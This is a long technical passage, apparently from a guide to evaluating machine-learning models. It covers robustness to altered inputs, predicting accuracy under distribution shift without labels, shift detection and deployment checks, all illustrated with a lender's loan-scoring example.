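If a model gets a share p of a question's versions right, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). Suppose one model always gets 95% of questions right and gets the other 5% right in half of their versions. The variance within questions is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, which is 51% of the total variance. Another model always gets 50% right, always gets 40% wrong and gets the other 10% right in half of their versions. Its variance within questions is twice as large, but is only 10% of its total. A high percentage can therefore mean that a model consistently gets most questions right, so the lender would learn more from the share of answers that change. Each version ran only once, so some of the variance may be random variation between runs.

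Typos also did more harm than most small changes in other studies. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, heavy keyboard typos lowered the scores of six models by 0.9 to 4.0 points. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Typos had the largest and most variable effect, while putting all the text in lower case had no measurable effect. The model with the highest accuracy on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost almost nine times as much from typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the test used only 500 requests and one random set of typos.

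The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models lost less accuracy on the French text, but their log-loss did not necessarily rise less. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between size and robustness among small open models. On one reasoning benchmark, Phi-4 lost 9.8 points while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly, though a model scoring near chance has little accuracy to lose.

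Researchers also generate typos in different ways, which makes it hard to compare losses between studies. *perturber* (2026) offers a standard catalogue of 68 text alterations to address this.

### Altered images and multimodal models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models that accept images and text with 49 alterations, most at three severities. Its main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows the average loss on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image.

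| Alteration | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Brightness reduced, high severity | 1.6 |
| Left and right flipped | 6.9 |
| Frosted-glass blur, low severity | 8.1 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 |
| Turned upside down by flipping | 10.3 |

Most low-severity alterations lowered a model's score by no more than 1 point, but the worst alteration overall lowered it by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model. The most harmful alterations distorted shapes or resampled the image. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these disrupt the small patches that image encoders divide a picture into. The lender therefore needs to test the software that resizes payslips as much as the applicants' cameras.

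Frosted-glass blur hurt performance more at low severity than at high. An evaluator who finds a reversal like this should look at the altered images to check whether the severity settings are out of order. Small reversals may also be due to chance. Saxena and colleagues argue that their reversals reflect real model behaviour because each alteration used a fixed random seed, but a fixed seed only makes the result repeatable. Another sample of questions could reverse the order. Their second benchmark had 532 questions, so a change in one answer could turn a flat curve into a reversal.

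### When the correct answer has changed

Altering an input can change its correct answer. Flipping a photograph moves the left-hand object to the right, and inverting the colours turns a white car black. Saxena and colleagues scored the altered images against the original answers, so for questions about position or colour, some of the measured drop in performance may come from correct answers marked as wrong. In text, a typo that turns "now" into "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and swapping two digits can turn an income of $3,800 into $8,300.

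To tell these cases from model failures, people have to answer the altered inputs without seeing the originals or the model's answers. Suppose the lender fades 200 payslips and the model's reading changes on 30 of them, an apparent failure rate of 15%. Two reviewers find that 20 of the 200 are no longer readable, including 12 of the 30 that changed. That leaves 18 failures among 180 readable payslips, or 10%. The model should have asked for a new photograph of each of the 20 unreadable payslips, but it never did. An invariance test would still have counted 8 of them as passes because the model repeated its original reading.

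Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check their alterations and had three experts review samples of the riskiest types. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it. Alterations that changed the correct answer are therefore unlikely to explain losses of several points.

As a control, testers can also run the unaltered inputs twice, as in the paired test for modality, to count how many outputs change at random. They can also pass unaltered images through the software used to make the alterations, because saving an image can itself affect the results. ImageNet-C, for example, lightly compresses every image.

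### Why training on the tests spoils them

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are a sample of the many ways a photograph can be degraded. If a developer trains on those 15, a good score shows only that the model can handle them. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur did not generalize to other kinds. They therefore discourage training on these 15 and provide four others, such as speckle noise and spatter, for use during development.

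Training on altered inputs is still sensible when users will send similar ones. If many applicants send blurred photographs of their payslips, the lender should train on blurred payslips and keep other alterations, such as creases and glare, for testing only. It should also repeat the tests after each retraining, because underspecification means that models with the same accuracy on ordinary test data can respond differently to altered inputs.

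When models are trained on huge collections of web images, even their developers may not know which corruptions are new to them. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found such models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data included similar images.

### Whether altered inputs predict natural shifts

A model can do well on artificially altered photographs but badly on real ones from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this with 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One of their natural shifts was ImageNetV2, new photographs that some of the researchers had collected earlier to reproduce the original test set.

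More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the study first removed this effect. The researchers fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the original ones. A model's effective robustness is its distance above the curve:

ρ = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on original images)

If standard models with 76% accuracy on the original test typically score 64% on the new one, a model that scores 76% on the original and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

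Among the models not trained in the standard way, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Comparisons with the other natural shifts gave similar results. The correlation may be low partly because there was little natural robustness to predict, since even the accurate models that stood out on the natural shifts were often only 1 or 2 points above the curve. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, and it didn't always work.

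Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that gains on artificial tests can transfer to real changes. They found that some methods helped with changes in texture and fine image detail, but not with others, such as geographic location. Taori and colleagues confirmed part of this, finding that training on heavily distorted images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest, since both found that the benefit depends on the type of shift.

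*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others. Taori and colleagues had also found that brightness and blur were more predictive than most corruptions, but training models on them did not make the models substantially more robust to new datasets.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on real images taken in bad weather or at night. The correlation was 0.76 overall, but it ranged from 0.87 for snow to 0.35 for fog and only 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes.

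Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to collect real images of such conditions, which goes too far given the results for fog and night. They also used raw scores, so some of the correlation probably arises because better models do better on both tests. The correlation can still help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show that a method for resisting artificial snow will work in real snow, or that the two kinds of snow lower accuracy equally.

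The lender can test how realistic its artificial blur is by blurring clear payslips to about the same degree as a few hundred real blurred ones, then comparing the model's accuracy on the two sets. If accuracy is 88% with artificial blur and 74% with real blur, the artificial version is missing something, perhaps the poor lighting that tends to accompany real blur. The lender could still use artificial blur as a quick check after each change to the model, but it should estimate accuracy from the real photographs.

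## Predicting accuracy on new data without labels

The lender can compare real blur with artificial blur by having someone read each payslip, but it has to wait a year to find out whether a borrower repays. By then it will have used its model on thousands of applications from the second region, so it wants to estimate the model's accuracy there from the applications alone. Every method of doing this relies on an assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

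### Accuracy on the line

The simplest assumption is that the best model on familiar data will also be the best on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides much of the evidence for this. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. The points often fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on newly collected photographs of the same classes (CIFAR-10.1), the R² was 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit. For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. Neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along that line.

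The lines are straight only on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The scale stretches out the range near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

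In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a slope a of 0.842 and an intercept b of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1. A model with 90% accuracy on the original test would therefore score about 81% on the new one, and a model with 95% about 88%.

Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple artificial case. Suppose each of two classes is a round cloud of points. The probit of a linear classifier's accuracy is the distance from the clouds' centres to its boundary, divided by the clouds' spread. If a shift brings the clouds 30% closer together without changing their spread, it multiplies every classifier's probit by 0.7. An accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9% and one of 84.1% falls to 75.8%, so the classifiers' ranking stays the same.

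The proof doesn't cover shifts that change the clouds' shape. Adding ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, while adding noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images gave 0.93.

If the line slopes upwards, the lender can choose a model for the second region by its accuracy in the first, without any labels from the second. Miller and colleagues list this as an implication but stress that it holds only for shifts that follow the line. They found an exception in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides. Models with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from a new one. The evidence on tabular data is also mixed. Liu and colleagues found that under concept shift, accuracy before the shift was often a poor predictor of accuracy after it.

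Even a line that fits very well may not show which of two strong models will be more accurate on new data. The fits cover models of widely varying accuracy, while a lender normally compares a few good ones. If each model's accuracy on new data can be 1 point above or below the line, and the line predicts accuracies less than 2 points apart for two models, either one could be more accurate.

### OODSelect and the subsets that reverse the trend

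A strong correlation over a whole dataset can also hide the opposite trend in part of the data. Suppose the lender tests three models on ten new cases.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | Right on all 10 new cases | Right on cases 1–4 | Right on cases 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 85% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 90% | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Model C is the best overall but the worst on the first four cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for similar groups of cases in seven sets of new data in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS 2025). They suspected that shortcuts, which raise accuracy on familiar data, were lowering it on part of the new data.

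Their method, OODSelect, starts with a matrix that has a row for each model and a column for each new case. An entry is 1 if the model got the case right and 0 if it didn't, so building the matrix requires labels for the new data. The program then looks for the S cases on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data. Trying every possible subset would take too long, so it gives each case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

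correlation + λ × (S − Σ sⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ controls how strictly. Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models into three groups. They used the first to find the subset, the second to choose the program's settings, and the third, which they had kept out of the search, to calculate the final correlation.

The chest X-ray test used 1,800 models trained on four public collections and tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Across all 71,433 new X-rays, the correlation was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of them, it was −0.60. The next table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

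| New data | Cases | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographed at another site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
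| Sketches, after training on photos, paintings and cartoons (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The size of the subset depends on the data. In PACS, the correlation had risen to about zero by the time the subset included 60% of the sketches, and it was 0.81 on all of them.

### Whether the search created the result

One objection is that a program told to find a negative correlation will find one, because 71,433 cases have so many possible subsets that some would show a negative correlation by luck alone.

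Testing on held-out models largely addresses the concern that the better models in the search failed on the selected cases by chance. If they had, other models would not be expected to fail on the same cases. The held-out models could still resemble those used in the search, so the researchers repeated the chest X-ray test using different network families for the two sets. The correlation weakened but stayed negative.

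Two controls rule out simpler explanations. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets, so a smaller sample alone doesn't reverse the trend. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified cases had correlations near zero, so the selected cases aren't simply the hardest ones.

The controls don't show that shortcuts are the cause. Different labelling standards could produce the same pattern, because the predictions of models that best learned the old hospitals' standard would differ most from the labels at a new hospital that used a different standard. The pattern would also appear in held-out models.

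The subsets were also tested on held-out models, not on held-out patients. Nobody has yet written a rule that defines these subsets and tested it on new X-rays, as an evaluator should do with any discovered slice. The chest X-ray subset would be hard to describe because it differs only modestly from the full set. For example, 68% of its images have the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% overall. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe the subsets of everyday images, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

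The trend did not reverse for vision-language models used zero-shot. Their accuracy on the selected cases correlated positively with their accuracy on the original data (0.62 to 1.00). The researchers caution that this doesn't prove such models are robust, since they may have seen both sets, or neither, in pretraining.

### A negative correlation does not make the best model the worst

The MIT news article about the study, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), makes a stronger claim. It quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. But a correlation describes the trend across all the models, not where any one model ranks.

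Suppose five models score 80%, 82%, 84%, 86% and 88% on familiar data, and 74%, 73%, 70%, 68% and 71% on a subset of the new data. The correlation is −0.73, stronger than the one for the chest X-rays. Yet the model that scored best on familiar data ranks third on the subset.

A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy falls. The 55,000 selected X-rays outnumber the rest by more than 3.3 to 1, so for each point a better model loses on them, it has to gain more than 3.3 points on the rest to keep its overall accuracy the same. Since overall accuracy rose strongly, the decline on the selected X-rays was probably small compared with the improvement on the rest.

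A hospital that cares only about average accuracy on these X-rays would still have done well to choose the model that performed best on familiar data. But the study reports that models with better overall performance did worse on some slices, such as patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest area. This is a reason to check slices before relying on that choice.

### Label noise and curved trends

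The correlation can turn negative over a whole dataset when models memorize wrong labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, using satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the class. They corrupted each training label with a probability of 50% and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when training on the noisy labels stopped before the models had fitted them all.

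A model can fit a mislabeled training example only by using its irrelevant details, because the relevant features indicate the correct label. This does little harm while those details stay as they were in training, but when they change, they can lead the model to a wrong answer. In the researchers' simulations, accuracy on new data fell as the amount of training data grew, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorize. Accuracy on familiar data still rose.

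A 50% error rate is extreme. In a second test, with coloured handwritten digits, the correlation stayed positive at low noise rates and became negative only at higher ones. A lender with a few miscoded repayments doesn't need to expect the correlation to reverse, but it should be wary of choosing a model that fits its training labels perfectly.

The trend can also be a curve. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one group made up about 90% of the cases and another about 10%. They tested the models on equal numbers of both. Accuracy on the small group formed a crescent when plotted against accuracy on the large one, and the crescent was more pronounced when the training data contained a spurious correlation.

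On part of the curve, models that did better on the large group consistently did worse on the small one. Suppose that one model is 1 point better than another on the large group and 2 points worse on the small group. The differences in overall accuracy are

familiar data: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.7 points

new data: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 points

The model with the better test score is therefore the worse choice for the new mix. With these proportions, this happens whenever the loss on the small group is between 1 and 9 times the gain on the large one.

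### Agreement on the line

Checking whether accuracies fall on a line requires labels for the new data, but Baek and colleagues found a way to check without them. They used the agreement between two models, which is the share of cases on which both give the same answer, right or wrong, and can be calculated from their predictions alone. For many pairs of neural networks, they plotted agreement on new data against agreement on familiar data, using the probit scale. When the accuracies followed a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

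| New data | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.857 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.411 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.226 |

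In principle, an evaluator can therefore train several networks, fit a line to their agreements, and use that line to convert each network's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the new data. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line gives an accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, and the true accuracy line gives 87.9%. If the agreements don't follow a line, as with the tissue slides, the evaluator knows not to trust the estimate.

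Baek and colleagues report that their estimates are off by an average of 2 points or less on datasets where the pattern holds, but a good fit doesn't guarantee an error that small for every model. On CIFAR-10.2, another set of newly collected photographs, the agreements fit a line almost perfectly. Yet at 95% accuracy on familiar data, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%, a difference of 4 points.

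The slopes and intercepts matched only for neural networks. Random forests and other older methods followed the accuracy line, but their agreement followed a different line, so a lender that uses boosted trees can't assume this method will work. There is also no obvious reason why agreement should track accuracy. Networks that all rely on the same shortcut can agree with one another and all be wrong. Liang and colleagues found that agreement-based estimates were systematically too high when the training data contained spurious correlations.

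### Average thresholded confidence

Another method, average thresholded confidence, needs only one model and uses that model's confidence, such as the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

Suppose the lender's model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled validation cases from the first region. The lender sets a confidence threshold that exactly 900 of the 1,000 cases exceed, say 0.72. It then runs the model on 5,000 unlabelled applications from the second region, and 4,100 have a confidence above 0.72. The estimated accuracy in the second region is 4,100 / 5,000, or 82%.

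The method allows for some wrong answers above the threshold, because an equal number of right answers below it offsets them. If 40 of the 900 validation cases above the threshold are wrong, then 40 of the 100 below it must be right. The estimate for new data is accurate as long as these two numbers are also equal there.

Confident errors upset this balance. Suppose that 600 of the 4,100 confident answers in the second region are wrong and 200 of the 900 less confident ones are right. The model is then right on 3,500 + 200 = 3,700 cases, or 74%, but the estimate is still 82%. The size of the mistake is

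(600 − 200) / 5,000 = 8 percentage points

Garg and colleagues compared the method with several others. One uses the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. Another trains two copies of the model with different random seeds and uses the share of cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. The table shows how far off each method's estimates were on average, in percentage points.

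| New data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Amazon reviews by other users | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

The new subtypes are kinds of animal or object that belong to a familiar class but were missing from the training data. Thresholded confidence did best on these too, but its estimates were off by 11 to 18 points, which is too far off to be much use. Farmers would be such a subtype for the lender, so relying on any of these estimates for them would probably be unwise. The comparison is from 2022, and newer methods may do better.

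### Why no method works for every shift

In the earlier example of the unrecorded mortgage type, suppose a model predicts that every applicant with the same file will repay. It is right 93% of the time in one region and 83% in the other. Its inputs, answers and confidence are the same in both regions, so any accuracy estimate based only on these will also be the same, and will be wrong in at least one region.

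Garg and colleagues proved more generally that unlabelled data determine a model's accuracy only if the evaluator's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels. Covariate shift is one such assumption if the training data cover every kind of input in the new data. Label shift is another, but the two can give different accuracy estimates for the same applications.

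Suppose half of the lender's 1,000 past borrowers repaid. The lender recorded savings for 450 of the 500 repayers and 200 of the 500 defaulters. A model that predicts repayment for anyone with savings is right about 450 repayers and 300 defaulters, an accuracy of 75%. In a new region, 800 of 1,000 applicants have savings.

Under covariate shift, people with savings repay at the same rate as before, 450 out of 650, and people without savings default at the same rate, 300 out of 350. The new accuracy is

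0.8 × 450/650 + 0.2 × 300/350 ≈ 72.5%

Under label shift, 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters still have savings. For 80% of applicants to have savings, 80% must be repayers, and the new accuracy is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

The lender can't tell from the new applications which figure is right. It has to find out why more people have savings, or wait for some of the loan outcomes.

### Testing whether the data have changed

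The lender can test whether the new applications come from the same distribution as the old ones, instead of estimating accuracy. A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of data and compares it with the differences that chance produces. A common method is to pool the two sets, split the pool at random 1,000 times, and measure the difference each time. If only 5 of the random splits produce a difference at least as large as the one between the real sets, the p-value is about 0.005.

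The tests vary in how they measure the difference. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity score k that is high when two cases are alike:

MMD² = average k within the old data + average k within the new data − 2 × average k between old and new

The measured difference between old and new data is near zero if old cases resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other. Black-box shift detection compares the model's outputs instead of its inputs, so it ignores changes that don't affect the predictions.

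A detected shift may be harmless. Suppose the share of applicants who use the website rises from 50% to 51%. With 100,000 applications in each set, that difference is about 4.5 standard errors, so a test will detect it even if website users are no harder to predict than anyone else. With 128 applications in each set, one standard error is about 6 points, and the test could easily miss a much larger change. The p-value depends heavily on the amount of data and doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses. A shift can even raise accuracy, for example if the new region has fewer borderline applicants.

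The opposite mistake is also possible, because these tests can't detect pure concept shift.

### Detecting harmful shift in tabular foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a detector meant to respond mainly to harmful changes. It works with tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which the paper calls prior-fitted networks (PFNs).

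CALD needs a small set of labelled, familiar cases, called the anchor, and a batch of new, unlabelled ones. It briefly trains the last part of the model, the decoder, to do two things at once. The decoder has to predict the anchor's labels correctly and to contradict the model's original answers on the batch. The quantity to minimize is

loss on the anchor + loss for repeating the original answers on the batch

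Suppose the anchor contains many salaried applicants who repaid. If the batch contains similar people, training the decoder to predict that they will default also pushes it towards predicting default for the applicants in the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch contains people unlike anyone in the anchor, the decoder can change its predictions for them without much effect on the anchor, and the anchor loss falls, so a low anchor loss is a sign of a shift.

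To set the alarm threshold, the researchers repeated the procedure with 50 batches of familiar data. CALD raises an alarm when a new batch gives a lower anchor loss than about 95% of those batches. If the lender fixes all the settings in advance, the chance of a false alarm on familiar data is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with batches of 128 cases. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 points, as happened in seven of the datasets. The table averages their results for CALD and four of the 15 other methods, giving each dataset equal weight.

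| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model's highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| Black-box shift detection on outputs | 88% | 47% |
| GradOrth (based on gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

Ordinary shift tests such as MMD can raise an alarm even when accuracy has improved. On the Adult Income dataset, where the shift increased accuracy by 9.4 points, MMD flagged every batch, while CALD flagged none.

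The researchers conclude that no other method matched CALD's balance between the two columns, but its advantage on these averages is modest. With TabICL, CALD detected harmful shifts about as often as a simple check of the model's highest class probability, and raised no alarm on harmless ones 12 points more often. The researchers also gave CALD some help by choosing its learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted. The 7% limit on false alarms doesn't apply to results obtained that way, although the researchers report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

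Some of the false alarms would be useful in practice. CALD raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches from a bank marketing dataset. These counted as false alarms because accuracy had fallen by only 4.4 points, but many lenders would want to know about a loss of that size. Its alarms on a hospital readmission dataset are harder to justify, because accuracy there had risen by 2.3 points.

The results also contain little evidence about harmful shifts in ordinary tables. Five of the seven harmful shifts were in images or text that another model had converted into columns of numbers. The other two were in a heart disease dataset, where CALD detected 71% of shifted batches, and a forest cover dataset, where it detected all of them. Accuracy on the forest data had fallen by 83.5 points, and most of the other methods also detected that shift every time.

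The mathematical argument that harmful shifts lower the anchor loss applies only to extreme shifts, and its conditions did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked them. But when they measured the conflict between the two training goals directly, it was weaker on shifted data in nine of the ten, as the explanation predicts. CALD isn't designed to detect pure label shift or concept shift, so it could miss a change in who repays.

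If the lender uses a detector like this, it should get some labels when an alarm sounds. Staff can check about 200 payslips by hand. Repayment labels take longer to collect, but missed payments in the first few months would give an early indication. Even if no alarm sounds, the lender should collect a random sample of outcomes from the second region. Otherwise it would not notice if similar applicants started to repay less often.

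## Deciding whether to deploy

Once the lender has its test results, it has to decide whether to use the model on real applications. That decision is easier to defend if the lender works through a fixed series of checks, each with its own evidence and a named person who can withhold approval.

### The checks in order

The order of the checks matters because failing one can make later results worthless. For example, if the test data contain no photographed payslips, good slice scores are no evidence of how the model will handle them. The table gives a workable sequence for the lender.

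| Check | Evidence | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended inputs | A written description of the use, test data that match it, and a list of applicants the test doesn't cover | Head of lending |
| 2. Simple baseline | Results for the model and the current scorecard on the same cases | Validator from outside the development team |
| 3. Minimum score per slice | Score, interval and number of cases for each slice named in advance | Validator and compliance officer |
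| 4. Stress tests | Failure rates, and the severity at which accuracy crosses the floor | Validator |
| 5. Calibration | Predicted and observed default rates, overall and by slice | Credit-risk manager |
| 6. Silent trial | Predictions on live applications that no loan officer sees | Manager of the loan officers |
| 7. Fallback | A rehearsal in which staff work without the model | Operations manager |
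| 8. Monitoring and withdrawal | Measurements, alarm levels, and the name of the person who can switch the model off | Senior executive |

The developers supply most of the evidence but do not sign off on any of it, because they have the most to lose from a delay. If they change the model after it fails a check, they should restart from the second check, because the earlier scores came from a different model.

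Comparing the new model with a simple baseline can end the process early. If a logistic regression on five columns scores within a point of the new model, it may be the better choice, because staff can explain it and it has fewer inputs that can go missing.

Calibration matters to this lender because it sets interest rates from the predicted risk of default. One way to check it is to fit a line to the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

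log-odds of actual default = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted default

A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, borrowers with a predicted risk of 2% would default about 6% of the time, so the lender would charge them far too little.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose two models reach the third check, and 10% of the test cases are self-employed people. Model A is right on 94% of all cases and 70% of the self-employed. Model B is right on 92% of all cases and 88% of the self-employed.

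| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the self-employed | 70% | 88% |
| Accuracy on everyone else | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Errors among 100 self-employed applicants | 30 | 12 |
| Errors among 900 others | 30 | 68 |
| Errors per 1,000 applicants | 60 | 80 |

B is 18 points better on the self-employed and A is 4.22 points better on everyone else. If the self-employed make up a share s of applicants, the two models have the same overall accuracy when

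(1 − s) × 4.22 = s × 18

which gives s = 4.22 / 22.22, or 19%. Above that share, B is better overall. If the self-employed reach 40% of applicants, as in the earlier example, B will be right 90.7% of the time and A 86%.

This calculation treats all errors as equally costly. If an error on a self-employed applicant costs k times as much as any other, the models tie at

s = 4.22 / (4.22 + 18k)

The share at which the two models tie falls to 10.5% when k = 2 and 7.2% when k = 3, and rises to 32% when k = 0.5. At the present share of 10%, B is cheaper if k is above 38/18, or about 2.1.

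The kind of error may matter more than the group. Suppose approving a borrower who defaults costs the lender $4,000 and rejecting a good borrower costs $500. If 20 of A's 60 errors per 1,000 applicants are bad approvals, its errors cost $100,000. If 10 of B's 80 errors are bad approvals, its errors cost $75,000, so B costs less even though it makes more errors.

The 19% is also an estimate. If each model was scored on a separate sample of 200 self-employed applicants, the 18-point difference has a 95% interval of about 10 to 26 points, and the share of self-employed applicants at which the models tie could be anywhere from 14% to 29%. Testing both models on the same applicants would usually narrow this range.

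If the lender sets a floor of 80% for every slice, A fails regardless of the mix of applicants. Setting a floor makes sense when the lender is unwilling, or not legally allowed, to offset one group's errors with another group's gains.

### What to do about a weak slice

Rejecting A isn't the only option. The lender could try to repair it or limit where it is used.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
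|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | The slice is rare in training, or the form omits a relevant fact | Repayment labels take a year |
| Reweight training | The training data contain enough varied cases from the slice | Accuracy elsewhere may fall |
| Use another model for the slice | Another model is clearly better there | The system must recognize the slice before predicting |
| Restrict use | Errors are serious and no repair is ready | Some applicants lose the service |
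| Send cases to a person | Staff are more accurate than the model on this slice | Cost and delay grow with the slice |

More data of the same kind won't fix a gap like the unrecorded mortgage type, which needs a new question on the form.

Reweighting can reverse the earlier example, in which training favoured a change that slightly helped salaried applicants and badly hurt the self-employed. If each self-employed applicant counts 1.5 times, the weighted loss changes by

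0.95 × (−0.01) + 1.5 × 0.05 × 0.15 = +0.00175

so training now rejects it. Weights do less for a large network that can fit every training example anyway. The results can also differ between places, as when adapting TabPFN-3 to rare groups helped in most tests but hurt in Massachusetts.

Using model B for the self-employed and model A for everyone else would give the right answer 95.8% of the time, which is better than either model alone. The lender can do this because applicants report their employment status on its form. It couldn't do the same for faint handwriting unless its system could detect faint handwriting. If the slice is a legally protected group, using a separate model for it may be unlawful.

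If staff judge self-employed applicants correctly 90% of the time, having them review those applications while A handles the rest gives 96% accuracy overall. The lender has to measure staff accuracy on the same kind of cases, because staff who are right only 65% of the time would do worse than the model. It also needs enough staff for the reviews. If the self-employed make up 10% of 5,000 monthly applications and each review takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 170 hours a month. If their share grows to 40%, it takes about 670 hours.

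### Refusing to predict

A model can also refer individual cases to a person, whatever slice they belong to. This is called selective prediction or abstention. The simplest rule compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of a review. If a mistake costs $600 on average, a review costs $30, and reviewers are nearly always right, then a review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds 30/600, or 5%. The lender would therefore accept the model's answer only when its confidence is at least 95%.

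Sending only low-confidence cases to a reviewer depends on good calibration, and it can't catch confident mistakes. If a lender's model is 97% confident about self-employed applicants but right only 70% of the time, none of those cases will reach a reviewer. The lender should report the share of cases the model answers and its error rate on them for each slice.

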